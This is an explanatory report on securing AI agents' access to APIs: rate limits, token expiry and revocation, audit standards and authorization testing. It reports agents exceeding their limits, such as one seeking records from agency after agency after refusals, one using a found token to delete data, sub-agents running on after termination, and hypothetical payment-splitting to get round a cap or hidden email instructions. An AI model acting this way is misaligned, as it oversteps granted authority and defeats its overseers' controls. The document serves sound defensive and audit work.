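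In this case, the first agency's refusal worked, but it did not end the request because the agent went elsewhere. A rule that suspended callers after five refusals might not have helped, because each agency could count only its own refusals. Only OpenAI had records of the agent's whole run, and it reviewed them weeks later. Controls on tokens would not have helped either, since OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had not needed an account or password.

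### Exposure and rate limits

Speed matters most when a caller is getting records it should not have and nobody has noticed. A rough model of the damage uses three quantities:

- r, the number of records the caller obtains per second
- T, the number of seconds until someone or something stops it
- N, the number of records the service would actually give this caller

The number of exposed records is then

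E = min(r × T, N).

In an invented example, a flaw lets company A's employees read other companies' invoices, and the service takes four hours to notice and stop the misuse. In that time, a person who opens one invoice every 20 seconds exposes 720, while a program that reads 20 a second exposes 288,000, or 400 times as many, if the service holds enough invoices.

A rate limit caps r. If the service accepts at most 100 requests a minute from each token, the program can read 24,000 invoices in four hours. The limit doesn't change the person's exposure, because three requests a minute is well below it.

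| Caller | Exposed in four hours, with no cap on records | If the service holds 50,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Person, one every 20 seconds | 720 | 720 |
| Program, 20 a second | 288,000 | 50,000, after 42 minutes |
| Program limited to 100 a minute | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Same limit, ten tokens | 240,000 | 50,000, after 50 minutes |

With ten tokens the program gets 1,000 requests a minute, which is most of its original speed, and with twelve it would recover all of it. A caller may not need to steal the extra tokens. Some services let one user create any number of API keys, and an agent that splits a job among ten sub-agents may obtain a delegated token for each. Renewing a token can also defeat a quota. If the service allows each token 5,000 requests a day and restarts the count whenever the application renews the token, a caller that renews hourly can make 120,000 requests a day.

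The service should therefore count requests by user, agent and customer as well as by token. The NCSC recommends limits on accounts, API tokens and logged-in sessions, and on how quickly anyone can create accounts. What the service counts also matters, because if one request can return 100 invoices, a limit of 100 requests a minute allows 10,000 invoices a minute.

Halving T, the time until the program is stopped, helps as much as halving r, the rate at which it works. To hold the unrestricted program to the person's 720 invoices, the service would have to stop it within 36 seconds, which leaves no time for anyone to read an alert. With the limit of 100 a minute, people would have about seven minutes to act, and that extra time is the main benefit of a rate limit in this example.

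Four hours may be optimistic. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email, and the government's own systems had detected nothing. A caller taking one record every 20 seconds would collect about 360,000 in that time. Over months, a slow caller can do as much damage as a fast one, though the agent in this case is not known to have kept going.

Lowering N is more reliable than either. If the invoicing service checks ownership on every request, a program with Maria's token can read only A's forty invoices. At 20 a second, it finishes in two seconds, but Maria is already allowed to read all of them.

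The model leaves out harm that doesn't grow with the number of records. One internal note about a negotiation may be worth more than a thousand paid invoices. The PocketOS deletion took a single request, so no rate limit would have prevented it.

#### Limits and well-meaning agents

Rate limits also protect services from agents that aren't meant to attack them. Lane describes a well-intentioned agent that sends thousands of requests a second, retries aggressively after errors and ignores limits that the API's owner assumed everyone would respect. Its traffic looks much like an attacker's, so the service has to withstand both without being able to tell them apart. Lane doesn't measure how common this is.

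A strict limit can also slow or block legitimate work. A nightly job that reads 30,000 records would take five hours at 100 a minute, so the service might give that job a separate, higher limit. If all of A's agents share one allowance, a faulty agent can use it up and delay payments due that day. Giving each agent its own allowance within a company-wide maximum reduces this problem, provided the service can identify which agent is calling.

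### Baselines built on people

To detect misuse faster, security teams often compare an account's activity with a behavior baseline, a profile of what is normal for that account. Maria's baseline might be reading sixty invoices a day, during office hours, from one building. Suppose she asks her agent to reconcile last year's accounts overnight, and it reads 2,000 invoices in two minutes at 3 a.m. If the agent uses her credential, the monitoring software will report a probable theft.

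If legitimate agent runs trigger fifty false alarms a day and one real theft occurs in a year, staff have to dismiss about 18,000 alarms to find it. They are more likely to raise the alarm threshold or exempt the accounts that agents use. After that, a thief with Maria's token can read 2,000 invoices in two minutes without triggering an alarm.

The baseline can also miss a program that imitates a person's pace. A person could plausibly read one invoice every 20 seconds, but a program can do so without sleeping and read 4,320 a day. A check on daily totals would catch this, but a check on requests per minute would not. People also have trouble catching what automated checks miss. The NCSC and its partner agencies in four other countries warn that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than humans can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing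 Agentic AI Use*.

An agent with its own identity can have its own baseline of normal activity. For a fixed job, this may be tighter than any human baseline. If a reconciliation agent has read the same three tables every night for a year, a request for a fourth deserves attention. An agent that handles supplier disputes is harder to profile, because each dispute requires different records and a new version of the model may suddenly change its behavior.

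Some signals depend less on pace, such as a run of consecutive invoice numbers, a cluster of refusals, or requests for customers unrelated to the task. The NCSC also suggests honeytokens, decoys placed where no legitimate user would go. A fake API key in a settings file is one example. An agent looking for a working key might try it without any attacker's involvement. A would still learn from the alarm that one of its agents uses credentials nobody gave it.

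### The life of a credential

A credential can go wrong at several points between its creation and its cancellation. Suppose an engineer at A needs a token for a weekly report on overdue invoices. The engineer creates a token for the whole account because that is quickest, but this token can also pay and delete invoices. The report only reads invoices, so months of normal activity don't reveal the extra permissions. The token's reach, meaning everything it permits, is much greater than its recorded use.

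The engineer stores the token in a settings file. Copies end up in a code repository, a backup and a debugging log, and each copy works as well as the original. Someone later cancels the report but doesn't revoke the token.

In October, an agent fixing an unrelated error searches the project's files and finds the token. A colleague might have found it too, but might also have wondered whose it was. The PocketOS agent obtained its token similarly. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the security chief at the data-access company Immuta, says that agents may use resources their user never meant them to touch, such as available APIs. He wants permissions to expire when the work is finished. His company has a commercial interest in tighter controls, and he draws on experience rather than incident counts.

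Prevention at this stage means keeping tokens out of anything the agent can read, which includes finding and removing the stray copies.

**Replay** means presenting a copied credential as if one were its rightful holder, which works with any bearer token. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organizations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public applications or remote services. The figure combines these entry methods, so it doesn't give the share that involved stolen credentials.

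**Expiry** limits T even if nobody notices the theft. With a token that lasts an hour, the program that reads 20 invoices a second can read at most 72,000. A five-minute token reduces that to 6,000, and adding the rate limit reduces it to 500. These caps no longer apply if the thief also takes the refresh token, and they never applied to the engineer's token if it had no expiry date.

**Revocation** means cancelling a credential before it expires. To revoke the March token, someone at A has to know that it exists, and the cancellation then has to take effect at every service that accepts the token.

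#### NIST's guidance of September 2026

NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote NIST IR 8587 to help federal agencies and their cloud providers protect tokens. NIST (2026) announced the final version on September 15, 2026. Conformance is voluntary unless a policy or agreement requires it. The guidance includes only high-level considerations for AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

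Much of the NIST and CISA playbook concerns the keys that authorization servers use to sign tokens. Stealing a signing key is more dangerous than stealing a token, because the thief can forge tokens for anyone instead of being limited to what one token permits. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) reports that NIST cites an attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to enter government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft's investigation of the attack, known as Storm-0558, found that the key belonged to a system for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's services also accepted it for business accounts because of a validation failure.

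The guidance therefore recommends that a service accept a token only after checking that the service trusts the signing key, that the expected issuer created the token, that the token was meant for this service, and that the token is within its validity period. For high-impact systems, it recommends using a signing key for no more than 90 days.

The guidance describes ways for identity providers and services to notify one another that a token or session has ended. According to the guidance, system-wide revocation isn't always possible when services can validate tokens without checking with a central service. Short token lifetimes are then the main protection.

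It also divides the work. The provider has to issue tokens securely and make controls and logs available, while the customer has to configure access and review permissions. In the example, the provider could offer A a read-only token, but only A could notice that its engineer had chosen a broader one.

The guidance mainly covers tokens that an authorization server signs with a private key and a service verifies with the matching public key. Simple API keys are largely out of scope, so an organization could follow the guidance closely and still have the March token in its settings file.

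### Tokens that work only for their holder

A sender-constrained token is useless without a private key that the token's rightful holder never sends. The two standard designs are DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) and mutual TLS.

With **DPoP**, the agent's application generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and gives the public one to the authorization server, which writes a fingerprint of that public key into the token. The application then signs a short statement for each request:

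```
method     POST
address    https://invoices.example/invoices/1041/payments
time       11:45:07
number     b8e2...            (new for every request)
token      a hash of the access token
```

The invoicing service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint in the token and that the signed statement is recent and describes this request. Someone who copied the token from a log can't produce the signature. If they also copied the signed statement, they could reuse it only briefly and for the same method and address. The service can refuse the reused statement if it stores the numbers it has already received.

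The statement doesn't cover the request body. If the body contains the payment amount, a compromised gateway that handles the decrypted request could change $2,000 to $9,000, and the signature would still be valid.

With **mutual TLS**, the agent's application and the server both prove their identity with certificates when they set up an encrypted connection. On an ordinary secure connection, only the server does. The application presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of that certificate in the token, and the invoicing service checks it against the certificate used on the connection. The organization has to issue and renew certificates for its agents. If the encrypted connection ends at a gateway, the service behind it has to rely on the gateway to report which certificate the caller used.

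Either design would stop most replay of tokens found in logs, backups and repositories, but wouldn't narrow a token's scope or add a missing ownership check. Both designs fail if someone stores the private key in the same file as the token, or if an attacker has stolen the authorization server's signing key and can forge a token tied to their own key.

For agents, the largest gap is misuse of a token by its rightful holder. If a hidden instruction in an email leads Maria's agent to request a payment, the application will attach her token and sign the statement as usual. An MCP server that runs tool calls for any caller will likewise attach its own token and sign with its own key. An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to use a key stored there even if it can't copy the key. The token that the PocketOS agent found would have been harmless only if the agent couldn't use the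 matching key.

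## The standards an audit measures agent access against

Suppose the agent that writes A's overdue-invoice report holds a token that can also delete invoices. One auditor might call that excessive, while another might accept it because a manager approved the token. To settle the disagreement, they need audit criteria, the stated requirements that auditors judge a control against.

### Making "appropriate access" testable

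Suppose A's security policy says only that "agents have appropriate access". Almost any arrangement could pass, because A can always argue that what it did was appropriate. A testable version has to say which requests it covers, what must be true of them, and over what period. For payments, A might write:

For every payment request that an agent sent between July 1 and September 30, 2026,

1. the invoicing service paid only if the invoice belonged to the company of the employee the agent was acting for;
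2. it paid only if that employee had held the right to pay invoices at some time in the preceding 15 minutes;
3. it paid only if the amount, added to the agent's earlier payments on the same invoice, came to $10,000 or less;
4. it recorded the employee, the agent, the invoice, the decision and the reason in a log that the agent could not change.

Evidence could show that any of these is false. In an earlier example, A withdrew an employee's right to make payments at noon, but her agent's token kept working until 12:45. A payment at 12:10 meets requirement 2, but one at 12:30 breaks it. A could have defended both payments under the original policy.

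A service that refused every payment would meet the first three requirements, so A must also require that legitimate payments go through. The opening words also depend on someone being able to list the requests that agents sent. If Maria's agent uses her own password, nobody can separate its requests from hers, and the auditor should report that before testing anything else.

A precise requirement can still be a poor one. A limit of $10 million would be as easy to test as one of $10,000 but would protect almost nothing. Someone at A has to choose the numbers and take responsibility for them, and an auditor may say that they are too loose.

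Published guidance can supply the structure of an audit's standards. In May 2026, six national cyber agencies told organizations to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", as quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*. The specific resources, operations and times would still have to be filled in. Some technical rules are specific enough to adopt directly, such as MCP's rule that a server must confirm that a token was meant for it. NIST's token guidance, completed in September, is another source, but only on how to protect tokens.

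### What SP 800-53 already requires

The most detailed general source is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. It predates today's agents, but several of its controls explicitly cover processes that act on behalf of users, and an AI agent working for a user is such a process.

The catalogue sorts controls into families. The most relevant here are access control (AC), identification and authentication (IA), and audit and accountability (AU).

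| Control | What the organization or system must do | In the invoicing example |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Approve, review and remove accounts | Someone owns the agent's account and closes it when the work ends |
| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce the approved permissions | The service refuses to pay B's invoice 1042 for Maria |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give users, and processes acting for them, only the access their tasks need | The reporting agent can't delete invoices |
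| IA-2, user identification | Identify each user and link that identity to processes acting for the user | A can connect the agent's requests to Maria |
| IA-9, service identification | Identify and authenticate chosen services and applications before communicating with them | The service can tell `payables-agent` from other software |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what result, and who or what was involved | The log names Maria, the agent and the invoice |
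| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorized access and changes | The agent can't edit its own history |

Many controls leave blanks for the organization to fill in. AC-2, for example, requires that when a user leaves or changes jobs, the organization notify account managers within a time it has chosen. A's figure of 15 minutes in requirement 2 is the same kind of choice. If A never filled in the blank, the auditor can report the omission but can't say whether A acted in time.

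NIST also publishes three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. None includes IA-9, and only the high-impact baseline includes AU-10, which requires proof that a particular person or process performed an action. A company can therefore meet its baseline without giving its agents separate identities, and an auditor needs to check that the company adopted IA-9 before holding it to that control.

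Least privilege (AC-6) is the hardest of these controls to apply. trackr.live's *Non-Human Identity for Agentic Systems*, a blog post, argues that the access and identification families suit agents well "if you do the work". It points out that an ordinary service account runs the same code each time, for operations known in advance. An auditor can read that code, list the calls it makes and compare them with the account's permissions. An agent's code doesn't show which calls the agent will make, so the auditor needs a written description of its task, such as "reports overdue invoices; never changes them". Without one, AC-6 is nearly as vague as "appropriate access".

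#### Overlays for agents

An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by adding or removing controls, filling in blanks and explaining how to apply what remains. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. By March 2026 it had published neither agent overlay. A claim that a product "follows the NIST agent overlay" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which document it refers to and whether that document is a draft.

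The multi-agent overlay would be the harder one to develop, because the existing controls cover a user and a process acting for that user. They help much less when Maria's agent hands a payment to a second agent, which calls a third.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

If A doesn't run the invoicing service itself, it can't inspect the access checks. Instead, the supplier often provides a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria.

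The AICPA's criteria on logical access, meaning access through software as opposed to doors and locks, come under the heading CC6. Three matter most for agents:

- **CC6.1** asks whether the company has software and systems that protect its information from unauthorized access. The accompanying notes say that people, infrastructure and software should all identify themselves before they get access.
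- **CC6.2** asks whether the company registers and authorizes users before giving them credentials, and removes the credentials when access should end.
- **CC6.3** asks whether the company grants, changes and removes access according to roles and responsibilities, taking account of least privilege and the separation of duties.

These criteria are broader than SP 800-53's controls and don't specify how a service should check ownership or how quickly it should revoke a token. The supplier describes its own controls, and the accountant judges whether they meet the criteria. Two suppliers can therefore both get a favorable report even if one checks the owner of every invoice and the other relies mainly on roles.

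Readers of a SOC 2 report should read the description of the controls before the opinion. If the description mentions only employees who log in through the web page, the report may provide little evidence about agents that use the API. SOC 2 reports also list controls that customers must carry out for the supplier's own controls to work. Choosing a narrow token is often the customer's job, and the trouble in the PocketOS case began with that choice. Railway could have received a favorable report even while PocketOS kept a token for its whole account in a file.

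### NIST's ten design tenets

The ten principles for agent identity mentioned earlier come from a NIST blog post of October 27, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST presents the ten tenets as a starting blueprint for building identity systems, for companies and for consumers. In plain words, and as Biometric Update summarizes them, they come to this:

- An agent has an identity of its own, and others can trace it to whoever launched it.
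- When it acts for someone, that person has delegated the authority to it.
- It gets the least access it can work with, for a limited time, and someone can withdraw that access.
- The rules about what it may do are separate from its own decisions about what to try.
- Fixed rules, not a model's judgment, decide each request for access.
- People become involved when the stakes are high.
- A log records its actions in a form that reveals tampering, and the agent can't alter it.

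Most of this concerns access, while the log concerns records. Traceable identity concerns both, because a service needs it to decide whether to grant access and an investigator needs it afterwards.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. In its account, Biometric Update doesn't specify which tenets aren't fully met, but other NIST documents suggest what the difficulties are. In its August post, NIST says that short-lived, tightly scoped tokens that work at only one service are possible today. But work on credentials that tie a consumer's agent to the consumer is "still in early phases", and specifications for carrying limits along a chain of agents are still being developed. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were also still asking, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to make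 logs of agents' actions and intentions tamper-proof and how to connect an action to a person's authorization. Delegation through several agents and proof of what a person authorized are therefore probably harder to achieve today than limited access within one company.

The tenets need more specific wording before they can serve as audit criteria. "Temporary" access could last five minutes or a year, and NIST expects organizations to apply the tenets according to the risk. An organization could adopt the tenet and add that no agent's token may last more than an hour, which an auditor could test. Vague wording also makes survey results hard to interpret. Zuplo cites figures from the software vendor Kiteworks in which 60% of organizations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Without a stated time, "quickly" might mean a minute to one respondent and a day to another.

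An executive order of September 2026 directs US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI) in most of their official writing, according to ExecutiveGov. An "SI agent" in a NIST document is an ordinary AI agent, and the term doesn't imply that it surpasses people. Older documents still use "AI", so searches for standards need to include both terms.

### The NCCoE project

The tenets are part of a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for them. The project began with a February concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Among other questions, they ask how anyone can determine whether a user may see information that an agent has combined from several sources. Ordinary access rules handle such combinations badly. For example, Maria might be allowed to see each supplier's invoices but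 not a table that reveals A's total spending before A announces its results.

NIST received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents favored extending existing standards to cover agents than creating new ones.

On November 17, 2026, the project's page still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the center has published a summary of the comments, will take further feedback on a rolling basis, and has yet to release a draft project description. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the center outlined a demonstration in a software development setting. The final product will be a practice guide with worked examples. A company could depart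 from those examples and still have sound controls, so an auditor shouldn't treat the guide as a set of requirements unless the company has agreed to follow it.

The concept paper also initially excluded outside agents from untrusted sources. An agent that A runs is an inside agent to A but an outside one to the invoicing service, which doesn't control how A built it. A dispute between Amazon and Meta shows how little agreement there is on such cases. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from buying on its site, partly because Muse didn't identify itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. Amazon's terms require agents to include a piece of text in their requests. A tester could check for that text in seconds, but any program could copy it, so it would be very weak evidence of who sent the request.

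### OWASP's list for agentic applications

OWASP, whose list of API risks came up earlier, published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its entries are:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
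8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

The third is closest to this subject because it covers agents that gain or misuse access through delegation, inherited roles or leftover credentials. The second often involves access too, since an agent can do harm with a tool it is allowed to use.

A list of risks like the OWASP Top 10 helps an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor can't use it to determine whether a company passed. An entry such as "Identity and privilege abuse" describes something that can go wrong, not the state a system should be in, so customers learn little when a vendor claims to "comply with the OWASP Top 10".

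To use the entry in an audit, someone has to turn part of it into a requirement. Suppose A's agent keeps Maria's token in memory after she finishes, and then works for a colleague with fewer permissions. A could require that the application delete a user's token within one minute of the end of a session, and never send it with a request made for anyone else. A tester can check both parts. But the same risk includes permissions that widen when one agent hands work to another, which this requirement doesn't address. A company would need several requirements to cover the entry, and would still have to consider risks outside the top ten.

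### The October 2026 incident practices

Auditors also have to decide which events count as failures. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while organizations train or evaluate AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the practices are mainly for organizations that run agents on long tasks with little supervision, but can also apply to companies that use agents in their business.

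The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules or security measures its operator imposed. These measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must limit the task or maintain human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An action caused by prompt injection therefore counts as instructed and cannot be the primary cause of a control incident. Three versions of the same event show the effect. In each, A's agent has a $10,000 limit, and invoice 1044 is for $50,000.

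| What happened | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The agent splits the payment into five on its own initiative, and the money goes out | Control incident |
| It does so because a supplier's email contained a hidden instruction | Not a control incident, though possibly a cybersecurity incident |
| It tries on its own initiative, and the service refuses | Near-miss, if the risk was real |

The distinction makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know whether its model departs from instructions unprompted, but it is less useful for judging access controls. The invoicing service should have refused in both of the first two cases, and it failed in the same way each time. If A's auditor counted only control incidents, the report would omit one of the two failures. Classifying an incident also requires finding its cause, and a payment log alone won't show whether the agent had read a malicious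 email.

Several of the practices would make good criteria with little rewriting. Agents should have no access to the logs or monitors that watch them. Their network traffic should go only to approved destinations, through a monitored gateway. After an incident, the operator should confirm that permission restrictions work before restarting the agent, and check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's steps. The agencies also advise designing controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Although the practices are voluntary, the National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably.

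#### Whether the practices neglect the victims

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect the third parties whose systems an agent affects, as well as identity records. These records can show which credential an agent used, where it used it and who issued it. Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells detection and investigation of attacks on cloud systems, so it stands to gain if organizations take identity records more seriously.

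The practices tell operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it used only to reach another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders. The criticism about third parties is therefore overstated. But operators can do this only once they notice the compromise, which took OpenAI weeks in the Medicare case.

The point about identity records is harder to dismiss. The practices call for operators to keep model weights, network logs, tool calls and the agent's reasoning, and to revoke any credentials the agent accessed. The operator holds nearly all of that evidence. If A's agent got into B's records, B would need the invoicing service's log to learn which token the agent had used. B could read A's transcripts only after A had found the problem and decided to share them.

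## How to test access controls when the caller is an agent

Suppose company A tests its payments agent 300 times, with malicious emails in some of the inboxes, and the agent never requests another company's invoices. A has learned something about how the agent behaves, but not whether the invoicing service would refuse a request for company B's invoice 1042, because the agent never sent one.

An access audit has to establish what the agent's credentials allow, which may be more than the agent did in the trials. A new model, a new prompt or a more persuasive email can change the agent's behavior overnight, even if the token's permissions stay the same. A thief who copies the token, or another agent that finds it in a file, could also use permissions that the first agent never used.

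Some security tests of agents check only how the agent responds. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a method for attacking agents through conversation. The tester asks for something like all users' orders and counts the response as safe if the agent refuses on authorization grounds. The conversation alone doesn't show whether the service rejected a request or the model declined to send one.

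Behavioral trials are still worth running because they show whether the agent can do its job with narrow permissions and roughly how often it tries something forbidden. They can also reveal routes nobody had listed, as when an agent tried to change a dashboard's permissions directly. A tester can add each such attempt to the list of requests the service must refuse.

### What 300 clean runs can show

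If the agent commits a violation in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
```

Even if a trial of 300 runs has no violations, the true violation rate could still be near 1%. If A runs the agent 10,000 times a day, that could mean 100 violations a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but A can't tell from this trial. The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs without a violation, so A would need about 30,000 such runs to lower that limit to one violation a day.

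Published results have the same limitation. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) reports no attempts at the attacker's goal in 209 test conditions and gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the true rate. The formula above would give 1.4%; Liu's method is slightly more cautious. The calculation also works for false positives. For a system that blocks unauthorized requests, *BACGUARD* (2026) reports none in 1,732 realistic requests and an upper limit of 0.22%.

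These limits hold only if the test runs are independent and resemble later use. If 300 runs reuse the same ten emails, they are not 300 independent trials, and a real attacker will keep looking for an email that works.

The service is easier to test than the agent, because ordinary code usually gives the same answer to the same request. An auditor can learn most of what they need to know about the agent's access to invoice 1042 by requesting it once with the agent's token. Repeating the request a few times is still sensible if several servers handle requests, since one of them may run an older version.

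### The table of expected answers

The test has four steps:

1. List the agents, the credentials each can obtain, and the endpoints those credentials can reach. An endpoint here is one operation at one address, such as `DELETE /invoices/{id}`.
2. Write down, for each combination, whether the service should allow or refuse the request.
3. Send each request directly to the API with the agent's token and no model involved.
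4. Compare the response, and the records afterwards, with the expected answer.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends basing the inventory on the authority of the running process instead of the architecture diagram. The tester lists every destructive action the agent can take without a new human decision, including actions through other services and through endpoints that issue credentials or change policies. A diagram of PocketOS's setup might have shown a coding agent confined to staging, but the running process could read a file containing a token for the whole account.

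Official documentation can omit endpoints, so a table built only from it may be incomplete. The tester should also look through gateway logs and source code if they are available. In KushoAI's *State of API Security 2026*, 43% of the API descriptions that customers imported revealed at least one endpoint missing from the organization's documentation. KushoAI sells API testing and drew on its own customers' activity, so the figure may not be typical.

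OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* calls the table an authorization matrix. Its basic dimensions are the feature and the user's role, and data is an optional third. OWASP suggests storing the matrix in a file that people can read and a program can use to generate the tests. When developers add an endpoint, they add a line to the file, and the program tests the endpoint with every role.

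Suppose the invoicing service has 40 endpoints and three roles: one that can only read invoices, one that can also pay them, and a company administrator. The record in a request belongs either to the caller's company or to another company. The agent might use the employee's own API key, a delegated token, or a narrower token passed to a sub-agent.

```
3 roles × 40 endpoints × 2 ownership cases  = 240 tests
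240 tests × 3 kinds of credential           = 720 tests
```

At one request a second, 720 tests take 12 minutes, but deciding the expected answers takes much longer. The intersection rule can supply most of them, but someone who knows the business should review them. If a program derived the expected answers from the service's own settings, the test would confirm only that the service follows those settings, which might be wrong.

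The count is a starting point, because endpoints that don't refer to a record need only one ownership case, while a payment endpoint needs extra tests for amounts and accounts. If a tester can't get an account for some role, AppSec Labs' *authorization testing* guidance recommends reporting that part of the matrix as untested instead of assuming it is sound.

A few lines for Maria's delegated token might look like this:

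| Request | Expected answer | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 1041 | Allow | The response contains invoice 1041 |
| Read invoice 1042 | Refuse | The response contains nothing from B's invoice |
| Pay invoice 1041 | Allow | Exactly one payment exists |
| Delete invoice 1041 | Refuse | The invoice still exists |
| Set the amount due on 1041 to zero | Refuse | The amount is unchanged |

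The last column matters because the status code doesn't always show what happened. A service may return "200 OK" with an error message in the body, or carry out a deletion and then return an error because a later step failed. OWASP's sample program compares only the status code, so it would give the wrong result in both cases. The tester should check the records from a separate account that has permission to read them, so that a fault in the tested token can't affect the result.

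If the service times out or crashes on the request for invoice 1042, the tester hasn't seen it deny access. Liu records such outcomes as inconclusive rather than as prevention.

If a gateway enforces some of the rules, the tester should send each request through it and then try to reach the service directly.

### Swapping record numbers

The basic ownership test needs two accounts. Barach (2026), in *AuthProbe*, automated it in four steps:

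1. Log in as each user and request the list of records, which shows what that user may read.
2. Fetch every listed record as its owner, to confirm that it exists and what it contains.
3. Request each user's records with the other user's token.
4. Report a leak only if the request succeeds and the response carries the identifier of the other user's record.

With 40 records per account, this takes 162 requests: 2 for the lists, 80 as the owners and 80 as the other user. Barach tried the tool on two small services built for the test, with three records per account. It found all six improper reads on the flawed service and reported nothing on the corrected one. This shows that the method works, but doesn't measure how often it would succeed on real systems.

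AuthProbe gets its ownership information from the service under test, so it can miss errors in that information. If the invoicing service wrongly includes B's invoices in A's list, AuthProbe will treat them as invoices A may read and won't test them. An independent table of who owns what would expose the error. AuthProbe also tests only reading and doesn't account for roles.

A tester who only swaps ID numbers in read requests would miss flaws that let an attacker change, delete or trigger something. Kaur (2026), in *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*, examined publicly disclosed reports from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Of 84 confirmed object-level flaws, 39 (46.4%) were of this kind. In one, a Mozilla user could delete another person's account by putting that person's email address in the request. Companies choose which reports to publish,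 so the share in business software may differ.

In KushoAI's data, 91% of test suites check that the service rejects a request without a login, but only 29% check whether one user can reach another's records.

### Comparing the screen with the API

The tester performs each consequential action on the web page, captures the request the page sends, and resends it with the agent's token. The tester then varies the request, for instance by leaving out the confirmation field or calling an older version of the API.

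The comparison should cover both whether the service allows the request and what happens afterward. A table with only "allow" and "refuse" would have shown no difference between the two routes in the PocketOS case, because both permitted deletion.

### Expired and revoked tokens

Expiry and revocation need separate tests, because a service can get one right and the other wrong. To test expiry, the tester makes a successful request with a token, waits for the token to expire and sends the same request again. KushoAI found that only 18% of test suites do this, although expired tokens that still worked were the most common authentication failure in its data. Typically, the server had checked the token's signature but not its expiry time.

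To test revocation, the tester sends a harmless request every few seconds, revokes the token and notes when the API starts refusing the requests. If A requires revocation to take effect within 15 minutes, a token that still works after 16 fails the test. The tester then repeats the test with the refresh token and with any token the application obtained by exchange, since those may still work after the original stops.

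Surapani and colleagues propose a scenario in which queries before minute 45 must succeed and a query at minute 50, after revocation, must fail. They add a query that is still running at the moment of revocation and an agent that tries to reuse cached credentials. The correct outcome for the running query isn't obvious. As Zhou and Zhang explain, revoking a credential doesn't by itself cancel a request that the service has already received. To judge the outcome, the tester needs a decision in advance on whether a payment in progress should finish.

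### Sub-agents that ask for more

Suppose Maria's agent is allowed to pay invoice 1041, up to $2,000, and hands that job to a sub-agent. The tester acts as the sub-agent and asks the authorization server for slightly more, such as another invoice, a higher limit, a later expiry time or permission to delete. Each request changes only one thing, so the tester can tell which rule caused a refusal. A request for less, such as a $1,000 limit, should succeed.

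The refusal a tester should expect depends on the system's design. *AgentCap* (2026), a token system for agents, treats a request that would widen authority as invalid in form and rechecks every handover in the chain for revocation. For such a design, the tester should revoke the token of an agent in the middle of the chain and confirm that the last agent loses access too.

The tester should also stop the main agent and see what the sub-agent can still do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone terminates the agent that launched them. A's administrators might believe they had shut down the payment job while part of it was still running.

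### Sequences and shared limits

Tests that check each request in isolation can't detect a limit that fails only when requests are combined. To test the $10,000 limit on part payments, the tester makes two payments of $6,000 on invoice 1044, one after the other, and expects the service to refuse the second. The tester then sends both at the same moment from two agents. If the service reads the running total for both payments before either has updated it, both may go through. This error depends on timing, so repeating the test helps, and a single pass is weak evidence that the limit holds.

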